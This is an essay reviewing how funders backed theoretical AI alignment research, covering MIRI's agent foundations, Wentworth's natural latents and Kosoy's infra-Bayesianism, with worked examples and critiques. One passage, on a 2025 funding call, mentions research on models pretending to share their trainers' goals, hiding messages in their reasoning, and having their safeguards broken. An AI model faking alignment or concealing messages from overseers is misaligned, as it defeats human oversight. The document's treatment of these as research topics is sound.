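| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | Mainly a very positive new review of logical induction |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Combined judgements of a committee |
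| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Combined judgements of the same committee |

The 2017 increase came sooner than expected. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in safety had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with those credentials who was similarly excited about MIRI's work. It remained sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it now saw a stronger case that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

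In 2017, Dewey estimated about a 10% chance that this kind of agent foundations research, if it matured, would significantly help researchers build aligned AI. He thought systems that learned to reason from human examples and feedback were more promising. But so few people worked on agent foundations or were willing to fund it that he still wanted it to get some support, and he thought MIRI was about the right size.

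Open Philanthropy gave much less explanation for its later awards. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* refers readers to the earlier pros and cons and attributes the amount to the committee's combined judgements. Open Philanthropy gave the same explanation for its 2020 grant. With that grant and the last part of the previous one, MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy to cover about 60% of its budget for two years.

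These sums overstate what Open Philanthropy paid for agent foundations. The grants were for MIRI as a whole, and from 2017 to 2020 MIRI's main effort was a new set of engineering-heavy projects. The review of logical induction helped MIRI win a much larger grant just as it was turning to these projects. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed".

### What the funder asked for later

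Open Philanthropy's preferences are easier to see in its public requests for proposals. In 2021 it invited projects on aligning deep learning systems. In February 2025 it asked for technical AI safety proposals in 21 research areas and planned to spend roughly $40 million.

Most of the 21 areas called for experiments on language models. For example, applicants could test whether models pretend to share their trainers' goals, look for hidden messages in the models' written reasoning, or try to break their safeguards. Several other areas covered interpretability, including ways to monitor a model's internal activity and small "toy" models that make a phenomenon easier to study.

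Only a few areas left much room for theory. One was inductive biases, or why training favours one solution over another that fits the data equally well. Another was estimating the probability of behaviour too rare to show up in ordinary tests. The request also covered work to clarify the risks from powerful AI, and ambitious new ideas for aligning superintelligence. Agent foundations was not one of the 21 areas, although some of its researchers could have applied under the last two.

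The list fits the funder's 2016 view that safety research was probably most effective when closely tied to the latest machine learning. But language models had improved greatly by the time of the request, and experiments that were impossible in 2016 had become easy to run. The request therefore can't show how much of the change came from the funder's long-standing preference and how much from new opportunities.

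### MIRI turns to policy

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It thought the field was very unlikely to solve alignment before someone built AI smarter than humans, and it expected such AI to cause human extinction. It also thought the field, including MIRI itself, had made too little technical progress. Most of its researchers who answered a poll in autumn 2023 expected artificial general intelligence in less than ten years.

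Meanwhile, the public and politicians had been more receptive than MIRI expected. In March 2023, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs in a *Time* article that was the magazine's most-read page for a week. MIRI admitted that an international agreement to halt development was unlikely, but considered every other plan even less likely to work.

MIRI's research manager, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed with the new priorities. She thought research was MIRI's greatest strength in the longer term and wanted to hire more people to work on experiments. She also suggested using MIRI's experience in agent foundations to develop theory that could help regulators set safety standards.

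The agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, with no effort to expand it. MIRI said the team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June 2024 and continue as independent researchers. In August, Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet found funding. Discussions about the team's future, and then job and grant applications, had taken up much of his research time that year.

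MIRI greatly reduced its alignment research but kept some of it. Lack of money does not seem to explain the reduction, since MIRI had about two years of reserves at the end of 2024. Its leaders had lost confidence that technical work would succeed in time. The reduction left established theorists looking for the kind of grant that the LTFF usually gave to newcomers.

### Did Open Philanthropy judge the research correctly?

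Events since 2016 support the advisers' main prediction. Companies built today's most capable systems by scaling up deep learning, without needing a theory of embedded agents. MIRI's disappointment with technical progress also fits the funder's doubts, although MIRI was just as critical of the rest of the field. One early contributor to agent foundations wrote in 2026 that the work had little connection to the alignment of current systems. He still thought it was an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy, and left it to others to decide whether it deserved funding.

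Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues in a 2026 retrospective on the field that science advances through new concepts and that most alignment research no longer tries to find them. He partly blames Open Philanthropy's spending and the influence of people close to it.

In the second part of the retrospective, *What just happened?*, Ngo grants that Christiano was right about how AI would develop when he argued that people might build artificial general intelligence without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Ngo thinks the field then drew the wrong conclusion about what to study. Even if engineers build an AI without understanding intelligence, researchers might still need that understanding to align it. He now favours agent foundations for this purpose.

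Ngo also argues that working closely with real systems had a downside. Safety researchers at OpenAI helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. People preferred one such model's answers to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times its size. OpenAI later used the technique in ChatGPT, whose success brought billions of dollars into AI development. Ngo concludes that much of what people called alignment research was hard to distinguish from work to make AI more capable.

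This is a serious objection to how the field used empirical research, but it does not show that more money for agent foundations would have produced the missing concepts. Some readers doubted that intelligence has a simple theory. A defender answered that physics and biology also looked too messy for a simple theory before Newton and Darwin. Those examples show that a simple theory can exist where nobody expects one, but they do not show that intelligence has one.

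Wei Dai, who invented one of the decision theories that MIRI studied, objected that Ngo had ignored MIRI's poor strategy. MIRI had planned to build a self-improving "Friendly AI" with a small team that might include only one philosopher. Dai wrote that a larger grant from Open Philanthropy in 2016 would have funded that attempt. Ngo asked for evidence that this was still the plan in 2016. Dai cited statements from around 2013 that, as far as he could remember or find, MIRI did not clearly retract until much later. He added that a former MIRI researcher had told him about recruitment for a serious push to build advanced AI.

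Ngo replied that MIRI's plan would at least fail safely, because its first step was to solve agent foundations, and if that didn't work there would be nothing dangerous to build. But in the second part of his retrospective, he cited Dai's comment and accepted that MIRI had tried to justify building such an AI itself.

MIRI's 2016 statements to Open Philanthropy give Dai's claim about the money only limited support. MIRI wanted a budget for nine core researchers and several supporting ones, and planned to spend any further money on prizes for open technical problems. Extra money that year would probably have gone first to more theorists. Some of it might later have supported the engineering projects that MIRI started in 2017, which did not work out either.

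The best evidence for Ngo's side may be a later use of MIRI's ideas. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) developed a theory of agents that predict their own actions as well as the world. Most of the team worked at Google, and Hutter, who invented AIXI, was a co-author. The team adopted the embedded view of agency and used reflective oracles, which they called a "landmark" construction, to let each agent consider worlds containing agents like itself.

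In their theory, two identical agents playing a prisoner's dilemma can cooperate. Under standard game theory, both should defect, because each gains by defecting if the other's choice is fixed. But an agent that knows it faces a copy can treat its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do, and both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

MIRI's concepts have therefore proved useful to researchers outside its circle, which the 2016 reviewers gave little reason to expect. But those concepts have not yet led to a method for making a real AI system safer. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI-like agents with reflective oracles need unlimited computing power, a limitation Demski and Garrabrant had identified six years earlier.

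## John Wentworth and natural abstractions

In April 2021 the LTFF paid John Wentworth $35,000 to develop tools for testing what he called the natural abstraction hypothesis. The hypothesis is roughly that very different minds, human or artificial, will end up using the same concepts because of how the world is structured. Four of the fund's six managers gave his application the top score.

Evan Hubinger gave three reasons for the grant in the Long-Term Future Fund's report:

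- He found the project very exciting on his inside view. He thought a better understanding of abstraction would help researchers work out what happens inside AI models. The truth of the hypothesis also mattered for strategy, though he did not expect Wentworth's analysis to change his own mind much.
- He would have supported Wentworth even without this enthusiasm. Wentworth had done good work before, and Hubinger wanted to give him the same "sort of tenure" that he wanted for Michael Cohen.
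- Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski shared his high opinion of Wentworth's work. Hubinger considered MIRI researchers a good reference class for judging agent foundations.

Hubinger worked at MIRI too, so all these endorsements came from one small group.

The 2021 LTFF grant paid Wentworth to continue work on abstraction that he had begun by early 2020. The project built on *Alignment By Default*, Hubinger's favourite of Wentworth's posts. Wentworth's first LTFF grant, in late 2019, came at about the time he started on abstraction, so its influence is harder to judge.

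Wentworth planned to spend at least six months on the project and then reconsider, but he was still working on it years later. By then he had a collaborator, David Lorell, and at least one more funder. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) acknowledges support from both the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, without giving amounts.

### The hypothesis and why it matters for alignment

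A gear contains an enormous number of vibrating atoms, but an engineer needs only its angle of rotation to predict what the rest of the machine will do. Noise drowns out the other details before they can affect anything far away. Similarly, after enough collisions in a sealed box of gas, nobody can work out where a particular molecule started, but the total energy, number of molecules and volume are still the same.

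Wentworth generalised from such cases. His hypothesis has three parts:

- For most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away.
- These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought, such as trees and cars.
- Many kinds of learning system will arrive at roughly the same summaries.

People care about things like trees and friends, and rarely about particular arrangements of atoms. To give an AI a goal that involves trees, its developers need something inside the AI that corresponds to a tree. If the hypothesis is true, a capable AI will probably have such a concept, and a good theory of abstraction would tell researchers what to look for. If it is false, the AI may divide up the world in ways that have no human equivalent. Researchers might then do better to work on making AI systems use human concepts in the first place.

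In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth went further and argued that there was a real chance that the things people value are themselves natural concepts. A model might then learn them without special effort, and fairly crude training might be enough to make it act on them. But an AI can understand what people want without pursuing it, so shared concepts would solve only part of the alignment problem.

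Human values may also be where the hypothesis is weakest. One reader of Wentworth's 2021 plan pointed out that the concept of a tree depends mostly on trees, while the concept of justice depends partly on human instincts, which evolved through a long series of accidents that an AI does not share.

Wentworth's ultimate goal was an algorithm that could list the natural concepts of any environment in a standard form. He called it a thermometer for abstractions. Researchers could try it on simulated worlds, train several kinds of AI in those worlds, and check whether the AIs had learned the listed concepts. The obvious way to compute the list was far too slow because it meant averaging over every possible value of a huge number of noisy variables, and a shortcut based on linear approximations did not work well. Wentworth needed better theory before he could run the tests, so the project, which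 began with an empirical question, became mostly mathematical.

### Natural latents

The current theory is about *latents*, which are unobserved variables used in a model to explain observations. For example, someone might explain a series of coin tosses by the coin's bias. In *Natural Latents: The Math*, Wentworth and Lorell presented natural latents as a way to simplify and generalise several of their earlier results.

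Take two observable variables, X1 and X2. A latent L is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once you know L, learning X1 tells you nothing more about X2. In symbols, P(X1, X2 | L) = P(X1 | L) × P(X2 | L).
- **Redundancy:** you can work out L from X1 alone, and also from X2 alone. In symbols, H(L | X1) = 0 and H(L | X2) = 0, where H measures the uncertainty that remains.

Suppose two people photograph the same traffic light with different cameras. Let S be the colour of the light, and let N1 and N2 be the patterns of dust on the two lenses. All three are independent of one another. The first photograph is X1 = (S, N1) and the second is X2 = (S, N2).

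| Possible latent | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| S, the colour | Yes | Yes |
| (S, N1), the colour and the first camera's dust | Yes | No |
| A constant, such as the number 7 | No | Yes |

The colour passes both tests. You can learn it from either photograph, and once you know it, the dust in one photograph doesn't help you predict the other.

Given the pair (S, N1), the photographs are independent, because the pair includes S, the only thing they share. But the pair contains too much, because nobody can work out N1, the first camera's dust, from the second photograph.

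A constant, such as the number 7, contains too little information. You can "recover" it from either photograph because you already knew it, but it doesn't explain why the two photographs always show the same colour.

### Why two agents' latents must match

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem concerns two latents that each meet one of the conditions. Suppose M mediates between X1 and X2, and you can work out R from either of them alone. Then M determines R. The proof for the exact case is short:

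1. Fix any possible value of M. Given that value, X1 and X2 are independent.
2. Calculate R once from X1 and once from X2. The two answers always agree, because both are R.
3. Given the value of M, the two answers are also independent, because they come from independent variables.
4. Independent answers can always agree only if there is just one possible answer. If R could still be red or green with equal probability, the two answers would differ half the time.
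5. So each value of M leaves only one possible value of R.

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* restates the idea in terms of shared information. A mediator must contain essentially all the information that the two sets of data have in common.

Suppose that two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X1 and X2 but explain them with different natural latents. Bob's latent mediates between X1 and X2, and you can work out Alice's from either variable, so Bob's latent determines Alice's. The same argument works with the names swapped. The two latents therefore contain the same information, although Alice may represent it as "red" and Bob as "state 12".

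The theorem still gives Alice a guarantee if only her latent is natural, as long as Bob's mediates. For example, if Bob kept track of both the colour and all the dust on one lens, Alice could still recover the colour from his latent.

Wentworth and Lorell also proved that a mediating latent must be natural to have this guarantee. Bob can use either X1 or X2 as his latent, because each trivially mediates. To be sure that any latent Bob chooses will determine hers, Alice must be able to recover hers from X1 alone and from X2 alone.

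They present this as a partial answer to a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Two theories can make identical predictions while describing completely different underlying things, so agreement about predictions does not seem to guarantee that people can translate between the theories. Agreement does guarantee this when there is a natural latent. A scientist who wants a concept to survive the next scientific revolution could check whether it is natural in this sense.

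Many pairs of variables have no exact natural latent. Two bits that agree 90% of the time are an example. All four combinations of values are possible, so the only thing you can work out with certainty from each bit alone is a constant, and a constant leaves the bits correlated. An exact natural latent exists only when the variables have something exactly in common and are otherwise independent. Real objects rarely fit this description, so the theory is of little practical use without an approximate version.

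### The approximate version

Wentworth and Lorell measure errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If M mediates with an error of at most *a* bits, and learning either X1 or X2 alone leaves at most *b* bits of uncertainty about R, then learning M leaves at most *a* + 2*b* bits of uncertainty about R.

Their worked example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Carol tosses it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The two batches are independent once you know the bias, so the bias mediates exactly and *a* is zero. The majority side in the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same majority. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. By the theorem, the bias determines the first batch's majority to within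 about 0.12 bits.

Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. If heads has a 70% chance, both batches will have a majority of heads, but if it has a 50.5% chance, the majorities could easily differ.

The same reasoning suggests that temperature is an approximate natural latent for a gas at equilibrium. You can estimate it very precisely from any moderately large region of the gas. Once you know it, knowing the state of the molecules in one region gives you almost no information about the molecules in another region, unless the two are close together.

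But the theorem allows for errors only in mediation and redundancy. Alice and Bob must still make exactly the same predictions about X1 and X2. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth showed that agents whose predictions differ only slightly can have completely different natural latents.

For example, suppose Alice and Bob are predicting two strings, each of a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the strings are identical, but allows a chance of 1 in 2^50 (about one in a quadrillion) that they are unrelated. Bob is certain that they are unrelated. Alice's natural latent is the whole string, while Bob's is a constant, which contains no information. Yet if Bob is right, Alice's predictions are at most 50 bits worse than his, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Fifty bits is tiny next to a million, so a small difference in predictions by this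 measure does not guarantee a small difference in latents.

This is a serious limitation, because no two people or AI systems make exactly the same predictions. The example is artificial, and ordinary concepts may be much more stable, but the theorem does not guarantee that they are.

### A failed proof and its replacement

Wentworth and Lorell also use a looser kind of latent, which they call stochastic. Suppose the temperature of a room affects both whether a mirror fogs up and whether you get goose pimples, and both change at about the same temperature. Once you have looked at the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin. But you still don't know the exact temperature, so it is a stochastic natural latent and not a deterministic one, which you could work out from the mirror alone.

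In this case there is a deterministic latent nearby, namely whether the temperature is above or below the point at which both things change. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever there is an approximate stochastic latent, there is also a deterministic one with errors of a similar size. This would be useful because stochastic latents are relatively easy to look for in data. A researcher can search for three variables, each of which makes the other two independent.

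In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof, and that August they published their own in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. The proof relied on resampling, which replaces the latent with a new one drawn at random from its distribution given a single observable. They thought they had already proved that resampling approximately preserves redundancy.

In October, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that it did not, at least as Wentworth and Lorell measured errors. The pair thought there was a more than 80% chance that this was fatal to a large part of their theory. By the end of the month, Lorell (2025) had proved a similar result about resampling with a different measure of error. In August 2026, he and Wentworth published a new proof that a stochastic latent implies a deterministic one.

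The theorem about Alice and Bob was unaffected because it does not depend on resampling. In this case, discussion on the forum served as peer review within about two months, but that depended on two people being willing to check the details.

### The 2023 critique and Wentworth's reply

The most thorough published critique dates from early 2023, before natural latents. Three alignment researchers wrote it, one of them while a trainee in the MATS programme. They fully proved two theorems that Wentworth had only sketched, then listed what they thought the theory lacked.

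One of the two was the "telephone theorem", named after the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. It concerns information about an object passing outward through successive layers of its surroundings. Each layer can lose some of this information but can't add any. According to the theorem, the only information left after infinitely many layers is what the layers eventually pass on perfectly.

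The critics objected that useful concepts do not last that long. For example, a gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away, but noise drowns it out long before it could matter in another galaxy. A MIRI researcher who had once pursued a similar idea made the same complaint about a related theorem, which worked only for infinitely many variables. He wanted a theory of concepts like "window" in a world with finitely many windows. He shared Wentworth's hopes for the project but thought the technical results were oversold.

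Wentworth agreed about the infinite limits and said he had been working on the problem for months. He later admitted that finite cases were harder than he had expected. The 2025 theorem largely answers this objection, since it applies to as few as two variables and states how large the error can be.

The critics' second objection was that the results depend on how you divide up the world. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, you can tell from the position of either one which side the other is on. That redundancy can disappear if you instead describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them. Wentworth replied that physics provides a strongly preferred way to divide things up, because objects mostly affect their immediate surroundings. One of the critics was not convinced, since physicists find centres of mass perfectly reasonable. The 2025 theorem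 does not settle the question, because Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on what X1 and X2 are.

Information theory also doesn't account for how hard a calculation is. A well-encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. When Bob's latent "determines" Alice's, a translation exists, but it might take longer than the age of the universe to compute. Researchers who hope to read an AI's concepts need a translation they can carry out. Wentworth said he totally agreed and expected the representation of concepts to be his main subject for the near future. The 2025 theorem still doesn't guarantee that the translation can be computed in a practical amount of time.

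The critics also thought Wentworth had exaggerated his progress. He had described the core theory as about 80% complete and said it was basically proven that distant parts of the world affect each other only through short summaries. But he had not proved any limit on the summaries' length. Wentworth conceded that he had been "a bit overexcited" about this.

He defended his informal style, however. He thought academics often add rigour to make their work easier to defend, even when their definitions do not fit reality, and he preferred rough sketches until he knew which definitions were right. The critics agreed that this happens in academia but thought more precision would have helped him find the right definitions sooner. They also pointed out that in about a year and a half nobody else had formalised his two main theorems, so he could not count on others to do it.

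### Tests on trained networks

By the time of the critique, nearly two years after the grant, Wentworth had not run the major experiments the grant was meant to make possible. In April, September and December 2021, he had expected to start testing soon. In the summer of 2022 he ran some fairly simple checks on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. He said he used experiments mainly to guide his own thinking and was not yet trying to produce evidence that would persuade others.

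Other researchers have tested related ideas, mostly without reference to his theory. *Asking without Telling* (2020) examined two early language models, BERT and ELMo. The researchers trained a classifier to answer a yes-or-no question using a model's internal representations, but forced it to sort the examples into unlabelled groups first. The groups were stable, and some matched familiar categories, such as whether a name belonged to a person. Others reflected distinctions that linguists had not labelled in the data, such as the ordinary distinction between large and small numbers.

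Other evidence also suggests that networks converge. Different image-recognition networks often develop similar internal circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. Wentworth and Lorell also cite the success of merging separately trained models, and a 2024 paper in which Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared modern networks and argued that they represent the world in increasingly similar ways.

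Other results suggest the opposite. An early study comparing image-recognition networks found some features in one network but not in others. Different training runs of BERT generalised differently to new tasks. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda trained small networks on a type of algebra problem and found that they learned different representations, even when the architecture and the order of the training data were the same.

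Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues proved that two models can have very similar output distributions, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and still represent their inputs differently. The result closely resembles Wentworth's example of the million-bit strings, but applies to a family of models that includes common types of language model.

It is hard to know how much we can learn about nature from the positive results, because language models learn from human writing and might pick up human concepts even if the physical world did not favour them. The chess program AlphaZero is better evidence, because it learned by playing against itself, without studying human games, and researchers still found human chess concepts inside it. But chess is a small world with exact rules, and a concept that is natural there may have no counterpart in messier settings.

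None of these experiments measured mediation or redundancy, so none directly tested whether networks learn natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell offer only an informal argument that networks will. A system with limited capacity should favour natural latents because they are the smallest mediators. A system that can't rely on any single input should favour them too, because they contain everything it could recover from each input separately.

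It is also unclear what would refute the hypothesis. It concerns a wide variety of minds, so its defenders can dismiss any single system that uses different abstractions as an exception. One sceptic asked what would count as strong evidence against the hypothesis if such systems do not. *Abstractions are not Natural*, one of these criticisms, grew out of conversations at an agent foundations fellowship that the LTFF supported.

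The research area remains small. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* entry estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people were working on it full-time in 2025. Much of the recent work it lists is theory, including condensation, Sam Eisenstat's separate theory of concepts. It also lists Huh and colleagues' comparison of trained networks, although those researchers were not part of Wentworth's project.

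## Vanessa Kosoy and the learning-theoretic agenda

The LTFF sometimes paid for mathematics that its managers could not judge. For example, it gave Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 to cover half of her stipend for two years, while MIRI paid the other half. The fund had given her a grant of about the same size in late 2020. Kosoy works on what she calls the learning-theoretic agenda. She wants to develop a mathematical theory of agents that learn, then use it to prove that a method for aligning AI works under clearly stated assumptions.

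### Relying on references

Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the grant, wrote in Bergal and colleagues' report that he had engaged relatively little with the central part of Kosoy's agenda. The work was technically dense, and he had not found anyone who could explain it to him fairly simply. He relied on a decent number of positive references and on Kosoy's comments in other online discussions, which suggested to him that she understood the alignment problem deeply.

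Habryka guessed that her research would mainly expose confusions and mistaken assumptions about how machine intelligence will work, which would help researchers choose between approaches to alignment. He called this "Deconfusion Research", the fund's term for three grants to other theorists in 2019. But he was deferring to others so much that he did not particularly trust his own guess.

A good learning theorist could have told the fund whether Kosoy's theorems were correct and difficult. Someone who can judge whether the theorems would help make AI safe is much harder to find, because that person must know both the mathematics and the alignment problem. Habryka did not name his referees, so outsiders can't tell whether their opinions were independent of MIRI's. If the referees' opinions weren't independent, both halves of the stipend depended on the same judgement.

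The LTFF's money did not determine Kosoy's topic. MIRI had included an unfinished draft of hers in the 2016 review, and she and Alex Appel introduced *infra-Bayesianism*, the agenda's theory of decisions under uncertainty, in August 2020, shortly before that year's LTFF grant. MIRI worked on related problems and helped to pay her, so its influence is harder to separate from her own interests.

### Learning about a world too big to model

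Developers usually find out how an AI system behaves by testing it, but they can test only a limited number of situations. A theorem covers every situation that meets its assumptions. Proving one also requires researchers to define their terms. Petillo said in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* that anyone can join a discussion of what it means for an AI to have goals, but that the question is intractable without precise definitions.

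Kosoy's tools come from learning theory, which studies how much data and computation a learner needs. A typical theorem guarantees that, after enough practice, an algorithm will do almost as well as if it had known the rules from the start. To prove this, theorists often assume that the true environment is one of the hypotheses the learner considers.

Assuming that an agent's hypotheses include the complete truth can be reasonable for a board game, but Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that it is unrealistic for an agent in the physical world. Such an agent is embedded in MIRI's sense and too small to model its world completely, so its hypotheses never include the complete truth. A Bayesian agent, which gives each hypothesis a probability and updates it on the evidence, may then become very confident in a wrong one.

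An incomplete description can still be true. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the movement of its arm fairly well, but not the behaviour of the people around it, who may also react to the robot. A useful hypothesis could specify how the arm moves and leave open what the people do.

### How infra-Bayesianism works

An infra-Bayesian agent handles what a hypothesis leaves open in three steps:

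1. Replace the single probability distribution with a set of distributions, one for each possibility that the hypothesis allows.
2. Score each policy, or plan of action, by its expected utility under the worst distribution in the set.
3. Choose the policy with the highest score.

Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.7. The agent can take a bet that pays 1 on heads and nothing on tails, or accept a sure payment of 0.4.

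| Choice | Value if the chance of heads is 0.3 | Value if it is 0.7 | Worst case | Average under a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Sure payment | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent takes the sure payment, because 0.4 is better than 0.3. A Bayesian agent first has to decide how likely each possible chance of heads is. With a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0.3 to 0.7 as equally likely, the average chance is 0.5, so the Bayesian takes the bet.

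Now suppose the agent may bet on tails instead. Either bet is worth only 0.3 in the worst case. But if the agent tosses a fair coin of its own to decide which side to back, it wins half the time whatever the chance of heads. This guarantees an expected payment of 0.5, which is better than the sure 0.4. Kosoy (2024) points out in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that a Bayesian never needs to randomise, because some fixed choice is always at least as good.

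People often treat unknown chances differently from known ones. In a well-known experiment, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture. People usually value a bet that pays $100 less on the second urn than on the first, whichever colour they back. No single prior explains this, because under any prior the red and black bets on the second urn must together be worth $100. If the chance of red could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, each bet on the second urn is worth $40 under the worst-case rule, compared with $50 for each bet on the first.

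The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley had written standard books on the use of sets of probabilities by 1991. Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism adds a rule for learning from observations that keeps the agent from going back on its own plans.

For example, a bag holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow. Someone draws a ball. You win 1 if it is yellow. If it isn't, you hear only that it is not yellow, and you win 1 if you correctly guess whether it is red or black.

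- If you plan to guess black, you win on every black or yellow ball. That is 60 balls out of 90, whatever the mixture.
- If you plan to guess red, you might win on only 30 out of 90, because there may be no yellow balls.

So you should plan to guess black. But suppose you hear "not yellow" and forget about the yellow balls. There may be no black balls, so guessing black now looks worse than guessing red, and you switch. An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this by remembering, for each possible mixture, how much it stood to win on yellow. A bag with few black balls has many yellow ones, so guessing black still wins on 60 of the 90 balls, and the agent keeps to its plan.

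### Regret and what Kosoy has proved

*Regret* measures how much a learner loses by not knowing the right hypothesis from the start. Kosoy compares the learner's total reward with the amount that someone who knew the right hypothesis could guarantee in the worst case. In the coin example, that person could guarantee 0.4 a round, so a learner that averaged 0.37 over 100 rounds would have a regret of 3.

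This standard is lower than the one theorists often use, which compares a learner with the best choice in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy cite a proof that, in some problems with many steps, regret by the hindsight standard must be exponentially large.

In an example from Kosoy's 2024 work, residents of a small city drive to the beach or the cinema. The average total number of trips is fixed but unknown, while the split between the two can change unpredictably with the weather, the films or the traffic lights. Each day an algorithm sets the lights and then receives a count of the people who drove on each road. Kosoy proved that the algorithm's total regret grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of days. The limit on regret per day is therefore about a tenth as high over 10,000 days as over 100.

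The proof requires hypotheses of a particular linear form. Without this restriction, Kosoy noted, there are strong negative results even for some simple problems.

Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to tasks with several steps, where each action affects the agent's next situation. The best earlier upper bound on regret grew as the two-thirds power of the number of attempts, while theirs grows as the square root. Ignoring factors that depend on the size of the task, this lowers the bound for a million attempts from 10,000 to 1,000.

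In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), Kosoy studied learners that may predict several labels at once. A prediction counts as correct if it includes the right label and no label that the true hypothesis rules out. She proved that, up to logarithmic factors, the lowest achievable number of mistakes either stays constant, grows with the square root of the number of rounds, or grows in proportion to that number.

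The 2024 work was Kosoy's master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where Shai Shalev-Shwartz advised her. She then became a PhD student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion. University supervision provides some of the technical scrutiny that Habryka could not, though it does not settle whether the theorems matter for AI safety.

### Making prediction fast enough to use

In 2026, Kosoy released three preprints on algorithms that predict the next symbol in a sequence. She wanted a predictor that runs quickly, has a proven limit on its mistakes, and becomes almost perfect on many kinds of patterned sequence. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every pattern a computer could produce, meets the last two requirements, but no computer can run it. Deep learning predicts text very well, but theorists have not proved strong limits on its mistakes.

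The first preprint, *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026), covers highly repetitive sequences and sequences in which a simple machine can compute each symbol from its position. One example begins 01101001. Counting positions from zero, each symbol is 0 if its position has an even number of 1s in binary and 1 if it has an odd number. Position 5 is 101 in binary, which has two 1s, so its symbol is 0. A machine with two states can apply this rule by reading one binary digit at a time.

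In *Stringological sequence prediction II*, Kosoy (2026) gives an algorithm that learns machines of this kind when they read the position from right to left. For a machine of a given size, the limit on its mistakes grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length, so it is only about twice as high for a million symbols as for a thousand. She also found a predictor for a much wider class of patterns, in which symbols at regular intervals repeat earlier ones, but she could not find a useful limit on the memory it needs.

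In *Stringological sequence prediction III*, Kosoy (2026) describes a predictor that needs little memory but covers fewer patterns. She leaves open whether this trade-off is unavoidable.

### Is worst-case reasoning too cautious?

An agent that always prepares for the worst may give up a lot when the world is safe. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in a simple game. They presented their paper, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, at a Reinforcement Learning Conference workshop.

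An agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, one of which pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a risky world, the better-paying lever also has some chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world and instead planned for the worst case. The team compared it with Bayesian agents, measuring regret against the best policy for someone who knew everything about the world.

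| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Caution protected the agent against a badly wrong prior but gave no advantage when the prior was correct. In mostly safe worlds, it raised the median regret about a hundredfold. Whether caution is worth the added regret depends on how bad a catastrophe would be and how much the designer trusts the prior.

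Another of the team's experiments gives weaker support to the paper's title. One lever's chance of paying out was between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other's was between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent chose the second lever and did better in its worst case than the Bayesian agents. But the team had given those agents priors with all their weight on one extreme case. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second lever.

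Appel and Kosoy's theory partly addresses the charge of excessive caution, because an agent can consider several hypotheses and learn which narrower ones are true. Suppose the coin's chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.7 under one hypothesis, and between 0.55 and 0.65 under another. If the chance is always 0.6, both are true. Someone who knew the narrower one could guarantee 0.55 a round by betting on heads. A learner with low regret against both hypotheses must therefore eventually earn nearly 0.55 a round or more, so it can't keep taking the sure 0.4.

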